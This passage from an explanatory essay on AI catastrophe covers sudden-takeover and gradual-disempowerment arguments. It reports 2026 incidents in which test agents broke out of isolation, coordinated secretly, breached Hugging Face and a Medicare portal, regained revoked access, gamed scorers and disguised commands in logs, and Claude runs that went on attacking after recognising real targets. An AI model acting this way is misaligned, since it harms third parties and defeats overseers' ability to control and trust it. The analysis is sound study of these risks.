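The halt worked by loosening the coupling between the traders' computers. Trading was also unusually easy to stop safely. The exchange could stop everyone at once, a five-second pause did almost no harm, and officials could undo the worst trades afterwards. If AI ran much of a country's electricity or food distribution, operators might be unable to stop it without cutting off the people who depended on it, and they could not reverse any deaths that resulted.

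Such an accident would become a global catastrophe only if the failure reached vital services in many countries faster than people could disconnect them. Widely shared software makes that more plausible. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers around the world, grounding flights and delaying hospital operations. Technicians restored most of the computers within days, partly because the fault was easy to identify and the computers were not doing anything harmful in the meantime.

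### The argument for a sudden takeover

The argument that a misaligned system could suddenly take over the world has four premises: that intelligence does not determine goals, that most goals lead to the same subgoals, that AI will become far more capable than people, and that nothing will stop it in time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the first two in 2012 and developed the whole argument in *Superintelligence* (2014).

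In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence, a system that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks, would kill everyone if it were built with anything like present methods. *AI 2027*, published the same year by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a detailed scenario of how a race to build a superintelligence could end in human extinction.

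The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. As Kasirzadeh recounts, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. However intelligent it became, it would have no reason to abandon paperclips for something people value, because it would judge every plan by how many paperclips it would produce.

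The thesis establishes only that a superintelligence could have a harmful goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect one. Developers adjust an enormous set of numbers until an AI's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. As an analogy, they point out that evolution favoured humans who sought out energy-rich food, yet humans went on to invent sweeteners with no calories.

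Critics reply that developers have much more control over AI than evolution had over humans. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers can inspect and change every number in a model, and that models trained on human writing readily absorb human values. This is a good reason to doubt that a model's goals would be random, but developers can see every number without knowing what goal the numbers produce. The researchers who trained an agent to collect a coin discovered its actual goal only when they moved the coin. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object instead that the argument for existential risk relies on two ideas of intelligence, one general enough to outwit humanity and one too narrow to reconsider a goal.

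The claim about common subgoals is known as instrumental convergence. Even a paperclip maker that didn't hate anyone would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would then make no more paperclips. It could also make more paperclips if it had more metal, energy and other resources, including the matter in human bodies. Kasirzadeh gives a similar example, attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an AI takes over the Earth's resources to build computers that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics.

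The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow found that an agent with randomly chosen goals would tend to protect those goals, keep its options open and leave less to chance, but would have no general tendency to acquire resources or preserve itself. Many goals are also limited, so an agent that only has to book a flight by Friday, for example, would gain very little by seizing a power station.

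A system with a dangerous goal would still have to be capable of defeating people who resisted it. Bostrom argues that an AI good at designing AI could repeatedly improve itself, using each improvement to make the next, and surpass everyone else. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company automates its own research and goes from an AI that outperforms the best human programmers to superintelligence in less than a year.

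Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence is different from power, the ability to change the world. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a system could pay, persuade or deceive people into doing its physical work. In their scenario, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, recruits human helpers and eventually releases an engineered disease. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to become much more capable, so the two sides disagree mostly about how much time people would have to react.

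The last premise, that nothing would stop the system, depends on deception. A capable system would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, developers would therefore have to get their safety methods right the first time, because methods that worked on weaker systems would not be truly tested until failure was fatal. *AI 2027* adds a political reason why a system might not be stopped. In its scenario, a company finds evidence that its best system is misaligned. In one of two endings, the company keeps using the system because a Chinese rival is only months behind. The system and its successors cooperate with people for years while robots take over the economy, then kill nearly everyone within hours. In the other ending, the company slows down and regains control.

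The usual objection is that people can build checks that do not depend on a system's honesty. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) had a powerful model try to slip sabotaged code past a weaker, trusted model and a small amount of human review. Combining the weaker model with human review in the right way caught much more of the sabotage than simpler methods did. Weaker systems would also probably make clumsy attempts before a stronger one succeeded, which would give people warnings like the several they had in 2026.

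### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran them as agents on isolated virtual computers, without some of the safeguards on its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. They got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

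Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

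The agents were trying to pass their test. They had quickly found a way to get the correct answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. The agents also recognised that they were out of bounds. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined anyway because they thought the research would be useful to the group.

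Agents with a very narrow goal began collecting passwords and access to computers that had nothing to do with their tasks, which is some evidence for instrumental convergence. Their behavior is poor evidence for self-preservation, though, because some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, and several ended their own runs early as a result.

In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed some private data. OpenAI's July update (2026) adds that the agents used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Such tampering could have spread the damage to the many developers who download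 them.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but those on call advised that the test could continue. Agents then overloaded a server, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' access and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

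Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI to sort through its security alerts, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked them because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used an open model on their own computers instead. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

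By then the attack on Hugging Face had faded, mostly because many of the agents' runs had ended, but other agents had gone on to take control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. This set off the alert that led to their discovery. OpenAI stopped the test, shut down the research model behind most of the attack and delayed some of its largest training runs. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family of models.

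The agents also researched how to falsify the records of what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent disguised at least one command as another. The disguises were small trials meant to fool the scoring software, but people use the same records to supervise agents. The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, before the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

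### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations. In one incident, Claude reached an organisation's database, which contained several hundred rows of company data. In another, it published a malicious program that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

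These cases began much like the accidents Perrow describes. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left them with access. One of the fictional companies in the tests had the same name as a real website. Anthropic saw no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

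That explanation is less convincing for what some of the models did next. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but rejected the idea, partly because it took the 2026 date as proof that the scene was staged. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may be behaving better, but admits that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish this.

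The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, found all three incidents within two days and halted its cybersecurity tests. It notified the organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

A third set of incidents became public in September, when the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, this happened on 18 June, during research into public spending on medicines. The agent used the portal normally at first, then bypassed its blocks after being denied some information. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime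 minister, described the impact as relatively minor.

This breach did less damage than the Hugging Face attack, but it happened during a more ordinary task. The agent was only supposed to look up figures, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had instructed the agents in their cybersecurity tests to break into something. The breach also took longer to detect. OpenAI found it in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, report that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it.

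### From an incident to a global catastrophe

A takeover by a misaligned system would probably involve most of the steps below. The agents of 2026 took several of the early ones.

| Step | Observed in these incidents? |
|---|---|
| Entering real systems without permission | Yes, in all of them |
| Continuing after recognising that the action is out of bounds | Yes, at Hugging Face and in Claude Opus 4.7's runs |
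| Cooperating with agents that have other tasks | Yes, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents |
| Regaining access after people remove it | Yes, at OpenAI in early July |
| Falsifying the records that people use for supervision | On a small scale, to fool scoring software |
| Pursuing a lasting goal beyond the assigned task | Partly; some of OpenAI's agents worked for the group, but the group was still trying to pass a test |
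| Copying itself to computers outside its developer's control | None reported |
| Surviving a determined attempt to shut it down | No |
| Gaining the means to kill people on a worldwide scale | No |
| Defeating or outlasting organised human resistance | No |

A large model needs many specialised chips, so an escaped copy would have few places to run. But a group of agents might not need to escape. They could hide on their developer's own computers, interfere with the software that monitors them and influence the training of later models. OpenAI's agents took control of some of the company's research computers, but they made little effort to hide from people, and a security alert exposed them.

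The later steps are much harder. Breaking into a company does not give an agent a weapon that could kill billions of people. RAND, an American research organisation, has separately examined how AI might use nuclear war, disease or deliberate warming to cause extinction. A system that killed the people who maintain its power stations and make its chips would also need something to replace them, so in *AI 2027*, robots take over the economy before the killing begins.

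An accident could cause a catastrophe without most of these steps. A fault in AI systems that ran vital services in many countries could be enough if people could not stop the systems in time, even if no AI had a hidden goal or had escaped. People might not notice the fault quickly. Among the 2026 incidents, the breaches at Anthropic and Medicare went undiscovered for weeks or months, but none of the agents in those incidents was running a power grid, a water supply or a hospital.

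## How people could lose control gradually

People could also lose control of their societies by handing one task after another to AI, usually for sensible reasons, until they could no longer change how their economy or government worked. This could happen without an accident or an attack. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early version of this argument. Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, described a slow decline that could end in a breakdown. He doubted that a malicious machine would catch its makers by surprise.

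### Christiano's decline and breakdown

Machine learning improves by trial and error, so it works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. It has no similar way to find out whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Reported crime is also easy to measure, but a police force can reduce it either by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. If a city rewarded an AI system for reducing reports, the system would learn whichever method worked better.

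At first, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Later, the systems would become too complicated for people to check and correct, so they would give that job to AI as well. That AI would also pursue something measurable. Christiano expects people to keep getting richer for a while, and well-informed people to disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

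AI systems already pursue high scores in ways their developers did not intend. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, they routinely write a test's expected results straight into a program, or play down problems in their work. A programmer can often catch this by reading the code. Catching it would be much harder if the score measured public safety or prosperity and nobody could check it without relying on AI.

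The essay's second half is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that sought influence would have a reason to score well, because people would give it more responsibility if it did. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Influence is useful for many goals, which makes influence-seeking systems more likely. But training changes a system in small steps, so it might learn to do roughly what people want before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Influence-seeking systems would be hard to remove. If developers gave more responsibility to systems that seemed honest, they would also reward those that were good at seeming honest.

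These systems would cooperate as long as cooperating benefited them. Eventually a society might depend on them so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed or rebelled together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then start the breakdown, much as a shock does in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. The breakdown could also happen without visible destruction. Military leaders might find that automated forces ignored an order, and that the systems they would use to respond ignored them too.

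In the comments on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers could miss how violent this ending might be, since AI would control the armed forces by then. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of influence, and thought a robot takeover might come about a year after the slow decline.

### Why institutions serve people

In the fullest version of the argument, people could lose control without any AI rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly produce things that people want. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems cannot work without people. A government that let its population starve would lose its taxpayers and soldiers, whether or not it held elections.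 This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

If AI could do people's work, institutions would need people less. People would also have less power to steer institutions deliberately, since a strike has little effect on an employer that can use AI instead. Institutions would still have incentives to seek profit and power over rivals, but they would no longer need people to be healthy, educated or content to get them. Institutions that followed these incentives would drift away from what people want, and AI would make them more efficient at seeking profit and power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

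Institutions can treat people badly even without AI. States have carried out genocides, and markets have traded in slaves. But even the worst institutions relied on people to run them and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs, a limit that AI could remove.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and workers have received around 60% of that output for over a century. Companies pay wages, workers spend them, and companies then make what workers want to buy. Someone can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas are all trying to earn a living, and the customer has money to spend because someone pays for his or her work too.

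Earlier machines replaced people in only some parts of this circle. Power looms replaced hand weavers but could not keep accounts or teach children, so people still had other work to move into. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do almost any mental work better and more cheaply than people, including the new jobs it creates. Much of their argument depends on this premise. If people kept an advantage in some large and valuable type of work, they would keep some of their economic power.

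Workers could lose economic influence even while their wages rise. In a simple model described by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while AI takes over most tasks, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Wages then collapse shortly before automation is complete. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models much less automation in the European Union. In its main version, wages rise while workers' share of total income falls.

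Competition would push companies to hand decisions to AI. A company that had people review every decision would be slower than one that did not. Companies could also copy a good AI system for the cost of the computers, while a new employee might need years of training. Governments tax wages and regulate working hours, but have few equivalent rules for AI. People may also stop learning skills before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to take over translation is less likely to spend five years learning Japanese, so there will be fewer human translators to fall back on.

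Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people live comfortably on investments or state payments, but AI makes most economic decisions and most production serves purposes that have little to do with them. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet their needs because AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials. A family whose income doubled while the price of food, housing and electricity rose fivefold would be worse off, even if films and games were almost free.

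### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs and values as well as art and media. Ideas have always needed people to spread them. Harmful ideas can last for centuries, but those that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to disappear with them. If AI systems created ideas and passed them to other AI systems, an idea could spread widely even if the people it harmed did not survive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on their paper, accepts this point.

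In a small example from early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an unstable and hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it lasted because people found it interesting and spread it, and because models could easily reproduce it.

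The evidence on how AI affects individual beliefs is better. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million of Claude's conversations with users, from one week of December 2025, by whether they could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion that conspirators were following them. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

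These figures mostly measure the potential for harm, because researchers usually cannot see what a user does after a conversation. The problems seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend comes from conversations where users chose to give feedback, and the mix of users may have changed.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe problems than to the average conversation. A company that trained its models to earn approval could therefore make these problems worse without intending to. This is a small-scale example of Christiano's concern about easy measurements, since counting thumbs-ups is much easier than measuring whether the advice was good for someone.

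### The state

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states became more responsive to their people because they needed taxes and soldiers. Even dictators need police and troops who will obey. The August 1991 coup by Soviet hardliners failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Automated forces might carry out such an order. AI could also help a government identify the organisers of a protest before it began.

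*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control over armed forces until they had given up their authority. It adds that researchers lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even within the military. Without one, it is hard to say whether a general who follows an AI system's advice nine times out of ten has lost control or is using a good tool.

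Politicians could lose influence to an AI that only gives them advice. A minister might ask it which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means, and still sign every document. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains power as its user stops questioning it. A test before release might show that no single answer could do much harm, but it would miss the trust a user develops over thousands of good answers.

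### When a state no longer lives on wages

Taxes show the change in a state's incentives most clearly. In the European Union in 2023, according to Bastani and colleagues, workers received about 52% of the value the economy produced. Governments took about 37% of labour income in tax and just under 20% of capital income, which includes profits. The table applies rounded versions of these rates to a hypothetical economy with an output of 100 units, then to the same economy after AI doubles output and total wages fall to 20 units.

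| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 52 | 20 |
| Income from AI and other capital | 48 | 180 |
| Tax on wages at 37% | 19.2 | 7.4 |
| Tax on capital income at 20% | 9.6 | 36.0 |
| Revenue from both taxes | 28.8 | 43.4 |
| Share of that revenue from wages | 67% | 17% |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by 5% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Extra revenue if capital income rises by 5% | 0.5 | 1.8 |

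The state is about 50% richer but depends much less on its workers. Suppose a finance minister can afford either a training programme that would raise wages by 5% or a set of power stations that would raise AI production by 5%. To raise the most revenue, the minister should choose the training in the first economy and the power stations in the second. If workers refused to pay their taxes, the state would lose about a sixth of this revenue, compared with two-thirds in the first economy. Taxes on consumption, which the example leaves out, would keep the state partly dependent on ordinary people for as long as they had money to spend.

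The first stages would be much less dramatic. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, machines take over a further 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but workers' share of income falls by about 4.5 percentage points. Since governments tax labour about 17 percentage points more heavily than capital, they lose revenue equal to roughly 0.8% of output (4.5 × 0.17). The deficit rises by nearly 1% of output if public services grow as fast as people want. Taxes on wages would still supply about 63% of the combined revenue from labour and capital taxes, so European states would keep a strong financial interest in their workers.

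A government could avoid the larger deficit by letting services such as health care and education grow by 7.3% instead of the 11.3% that people would want. Bastani and colleagues do not predict whether voters would accept this or demand higher taxes on capital.

Taxing AI may also be harder than the example suggests. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country where the lasting profits from AI go to foreign owners as licence fees. Taxes on companies, robots or computing mostly miss these fees, and only a tax collected where the AI is used, such as a digital services tax, reaches them. A country that failed to collect such a tax could lose its tax revenue from wages without gaining much from AI. Its government would still have less reason to invest in workers, but it would also be poor and perhaps dependent on a foreign company.

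Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' earnings, in most cases by selling oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites them as a warning and argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But it overstates the problem by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea because the two had similar resource income per person and each had kept the same autocrat for decades. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

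Eibl and Hertog explain the difference largely by the threat of revolt, which gave Oman's rulers a reason to spend money on the population. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found any, and it has saved over $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. So a state that does not need its people's taxes may still treat them well if it has another reason to. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more worrying than the record of oil states because AI could weaken those other reasons too, by replacing the soldiers and officials whom even an oil state needs.

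### Why one institution might not correct another

People could try to use the state to repair the economy. In the example, the government could give every citizen an income from its tax on AI. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state for money, when the state used to depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the economic problem becomes a political one at the same time as AI gives the state less reason to listen to its citizens.

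A government could regulate AI-generated media to protect culture, but it would then have more power over what citizens read and believe. Citizens could demand more direct democracy to control the government, but voting would give them little control if they didn't understand what was happening, and they might learn about it mostly from AI.

Companies would meanwhile have reasons to spend money opposing attempts to correct this loss of control. For decades, the tobacco industry paid for lobbying and advertising that protected its sales from laws and public opinion. A company earning large profits from automation could do the same, and any favourable law would increase the profits available for the next campaign. Competition between countries adds to the problem, because a country that restricted AI might become weaker than its rivals that did not.

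These pressures don't make correction impossible. Governments eventually restricted smoking despite the tobacco industry's money. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out people's resistance. The pressures could exist whether or not such resistance would succeed.

### Why no hostile system is needed

An office that decides who receives disability benefits might begin by using AI to summarise applications, while officials still read every file. The summaries are good, so the officials start to check only one file in ten. A budget cut then removes half of the officials, and the rest handle only appeals. Later, AI drafts the replies to appeals too. Ten years on, a new minister wants to make the rules more generous, but nobody in the office understands how the current rules work in practice, and the only forecast of the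 cost comes from the same AI system.

At every stage, the AI has done what the office asked, and someone has had a sensible reason for the next step. No system has lied, copied itself or sought power. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think it would not be enough to make each AI system follow its developers' intentions. A company's system could increase profits and a ministry's could reduce costs, both as intended, while the combined result was something very few people wanted.

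Unlike Bostrom's account of a sudden takeover, the argument also does not depend on one system getting far ahead of everyone else. AI only has to keep improving until it is cheaper or better than people at most of the work that gives them influence. That is still a strong assumption about what AI will eventually be able to do, but it leaves open whether the change takes five years or fifty. A hostile system could make matters worse at any point, as in the second half of Christiano's essay.

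### Would owners and voters keep their power?

Critics point out that AI has no legal right to own property or vote. Shareholders could still dismiss a company's directors and voters could still remove a government, even if AI did all the work. Many retired people already live well on pensions and savings without anyone needing their labour. If people owned the companies that owned the AI, they could receive the profits and decide what to produce.

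But legal rights are useful only if someone enforces them. A pensioner relies on courts and officials, and also on younger voters who expect to draw pensions themselves. Wealth can also lose its influence. England's landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with enormous property and political power but gradually lost ground to industrialists, even though the law continued to protect its estates. Many people own very little to begin with, and those who own shares in today's companies might see new companies take over most of the economy.

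These replies are more convincing about ordinary people than about the richest owners and most powerful officials. Those owners and officials would have strong reasons to keep control of their AI systems, and enough money to pay for independent checks. If they succeeded, most people would lose their influence, but some humans would still have control. That could still be an existential catastrophe, since it might resemble the permanent dictatorship that Greaves describes. The owners would lose power too only if competition forced them to give AI so much authority that they could not take it back.

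### Could aligned AI defend its users?

If AI reliably did what its users wanted, people could ask it to warn them about harmful trends and help them organise. In his exchange with Christiano, Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it at once to build better-aligned AI, and to reverse problems such as social media that manipulates users to get clicks. He therefore thought a long period of partial control was unlikely, because people would either recover control or lose nearly all of it. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

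Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, accepts that a personal AI representative would help a little, but points out that companies and states pursue goals of their own. They would have AI too, and probably more of it. In Kulveit's example, individuals hold 60% of the influence in the world, and companies and states hold 20% each. If AI doubled individuals' influence but quadrupled that of companies and states, individuals' share would fall to about 43% (120 ÷ 280), even if every representative were perfectly loyal.

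This reply assumes that companies and states do not simply do what their owners and citizens want. It is weaker if personal AI helps people control those institutions, for example by explaining a company's accounts to its shareholders or a new law to voters. The AI would also have to tell people the truth when they did not want to hear it. Sharma and colleagues found that a model designed to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless sometimes gave higher scores to answers that were more likely to undermine the user's judgement.

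### Would losing influence make people worse off?

People often give up control without regretting it. Sharma and colleagues note that someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill but not the power to live by their own values. A society might similarly let AI run its hospitals and power grids because the results were better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people could remain numerous and prosperous after losing meaningful influence over civilisation. It counts the loss as permanent only if they have also lost every realistic way to regain that influence.

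Whether a comfortable life without influence would be a catastrophe depends partly on what one values. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be, even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer decide what to do with its resources. Someone who cares only about happiness might disagree if the comfort lasted, but people without influence could not ensure that it did. Oman's rulers shared their oil money partly because they feared a revolt, which a government with automated police might not fear.

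## The argument that a catastrophe needs no single trigger

People could lose their influence gradually without society ever collapsing. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis does end in a collapse, but many smaller harms make it possible. She proposed the hypothesis as an alternative to the way Bostrom, Toby Ord and others usually describe an AI catastrophe. She quotes Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad overall. Ord adds that an existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment in human history when humanity failed.

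### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

The usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, is that AI would cause an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller AI-caused disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

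Ord's remark is partly about how to use a word, and it leaves open how long the causes of a catastrophe take to build up. If a weakened society collapsed in 2040, he could call the collapse the decisive event and still agree that decades of damage had made it possible. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that Ord has contrasted nuclear weapons, which carry a small risk of sudden catastrophe, with climate change, which results from the combined small effects of everyone's choices. She complains that nobody had applied the contrast to AI.

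The two hypotheses differ more clearly on how AI would do the damage. In the decisive version, one superintelligence causes all of it. It can reach every important part of society because computers connect them all, and nothing limits its growth. The more computing power it acquires, the better it becomes at acquiring more. Predator populations, by contrast, shrink when they grow too large for their supply of prey.

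### Four premises

In the accumulative hypothesis, different AI systems cause different local problems, such as fraud, unemployment or a failed power station, none of which threatens humanity on its own. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) defends a closely related argument about polycrises, which are sets of crises that make one another worse. Bales sets aside the usual conditions for an AI takeover by assuming that no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has unlimited ambitions. The threats that remain are cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, lower wages and a concentration of wealth and power.

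This premise is the easiest to accept because AI already causes some of these harms, but they are far smaller than a catastrophe. The WannaCry cyberattack, which did not need AI, disrupted British hospitals in 2017 and cost the health service £92 million. The delays in treatment were serious for the patients affected, but Britain was never in danger of collapse.

Kasirzadeh's next premise is that disruptions spread selectively, through the parts of society most closely linked to a particular type of AI. For example, trading software disrupts markets, and fake videos disrupt elections. This requires less of AI than the decisive hypothesis does, because no single system has to affect every part of society. But if each disruption stayed in its own part, the result would be many separate problems rather than a catastrophe, so the argument also needs a way for disruptions to cross from one part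 to another.

One explanation comes from research on global systemic risk, the danger that a worldwide system fails as a whole. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the *Ever Given*, a container ship that got stuck in the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. It also describes a thought experiment in which 100 ladders are leaned against a wall and tied together. Each ladder is much less likely to fall because the others hold it up, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade is similar. A country with a bad harvest can buy food abroad, but a failure among the few main exporters would affect every country that relies on them.

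Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world has become more vulnerable to large shocks for two further reasons. It has become less diverse, for instance by relying on a few species of grain, so there are fewer alternatives if one fails. It also depends on technology that no individual fully understands. They accept that these changes have made the world richer and better at absorbing small shocks, which may be why people keep making them.

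The argument also requires the disruptions to amplify one another. Bales defines this as a combined harm much greater than the sum of what each would do alone. Hackers using AI might steal the instructions for a weapon that somebody else had designed with AI, or people who felt left behind by rising inequality might become more receptive to disinformation. Bales puts more weight on a general mechanism, which is that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with all the others. There are several ways this could happen:

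- Unemployment and inequality could create a large group of frustrated, ambitious people who try to overthrow the existing elite, with support from a public that has its own grievances. The resulting conflict would weaken the state.
- Responding to one harm uses up the money and staff needed for the next. At the worst moments of the COVID-19 pandemic, British hospitals had little capacity left for anything else.
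- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong, let alone what to do about it.

Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales gives the example of a dramatic AI accident that leads governments to regulate AI more carefully, which prevents other harms. He leaves such cases aside because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong, much as an engineer planning a space mission studies possible failures. This is a reasonable way to find dangers, but not a way to estimate how likely they are. Bales does not claim that a catastrophic polycrisis is more likely than not.

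The last premise is that society becomes less able to correct itself as the damage accumulates. Kasirzadeh describes a government that uses AI to watch its citizens. When they resist, it watches them more closely, which weakens the democratic institutions that could have stopped it. Researchers call this a destabilising feedback, because a change leads to more of the same. A stabilising feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room.

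Most of the argument depends on this premise. If a society fully recovers from each disruption before the next arrives, the damage doesn't accumulate. Societies sometimes come out of a disruption stronger. After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators made exchanges pause trading in individual shares whose prices moved too fast. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but the hypothesis requires the damage to outpace the repairs over the long run, and whether people would let that happen is a separate question.

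### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario called "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

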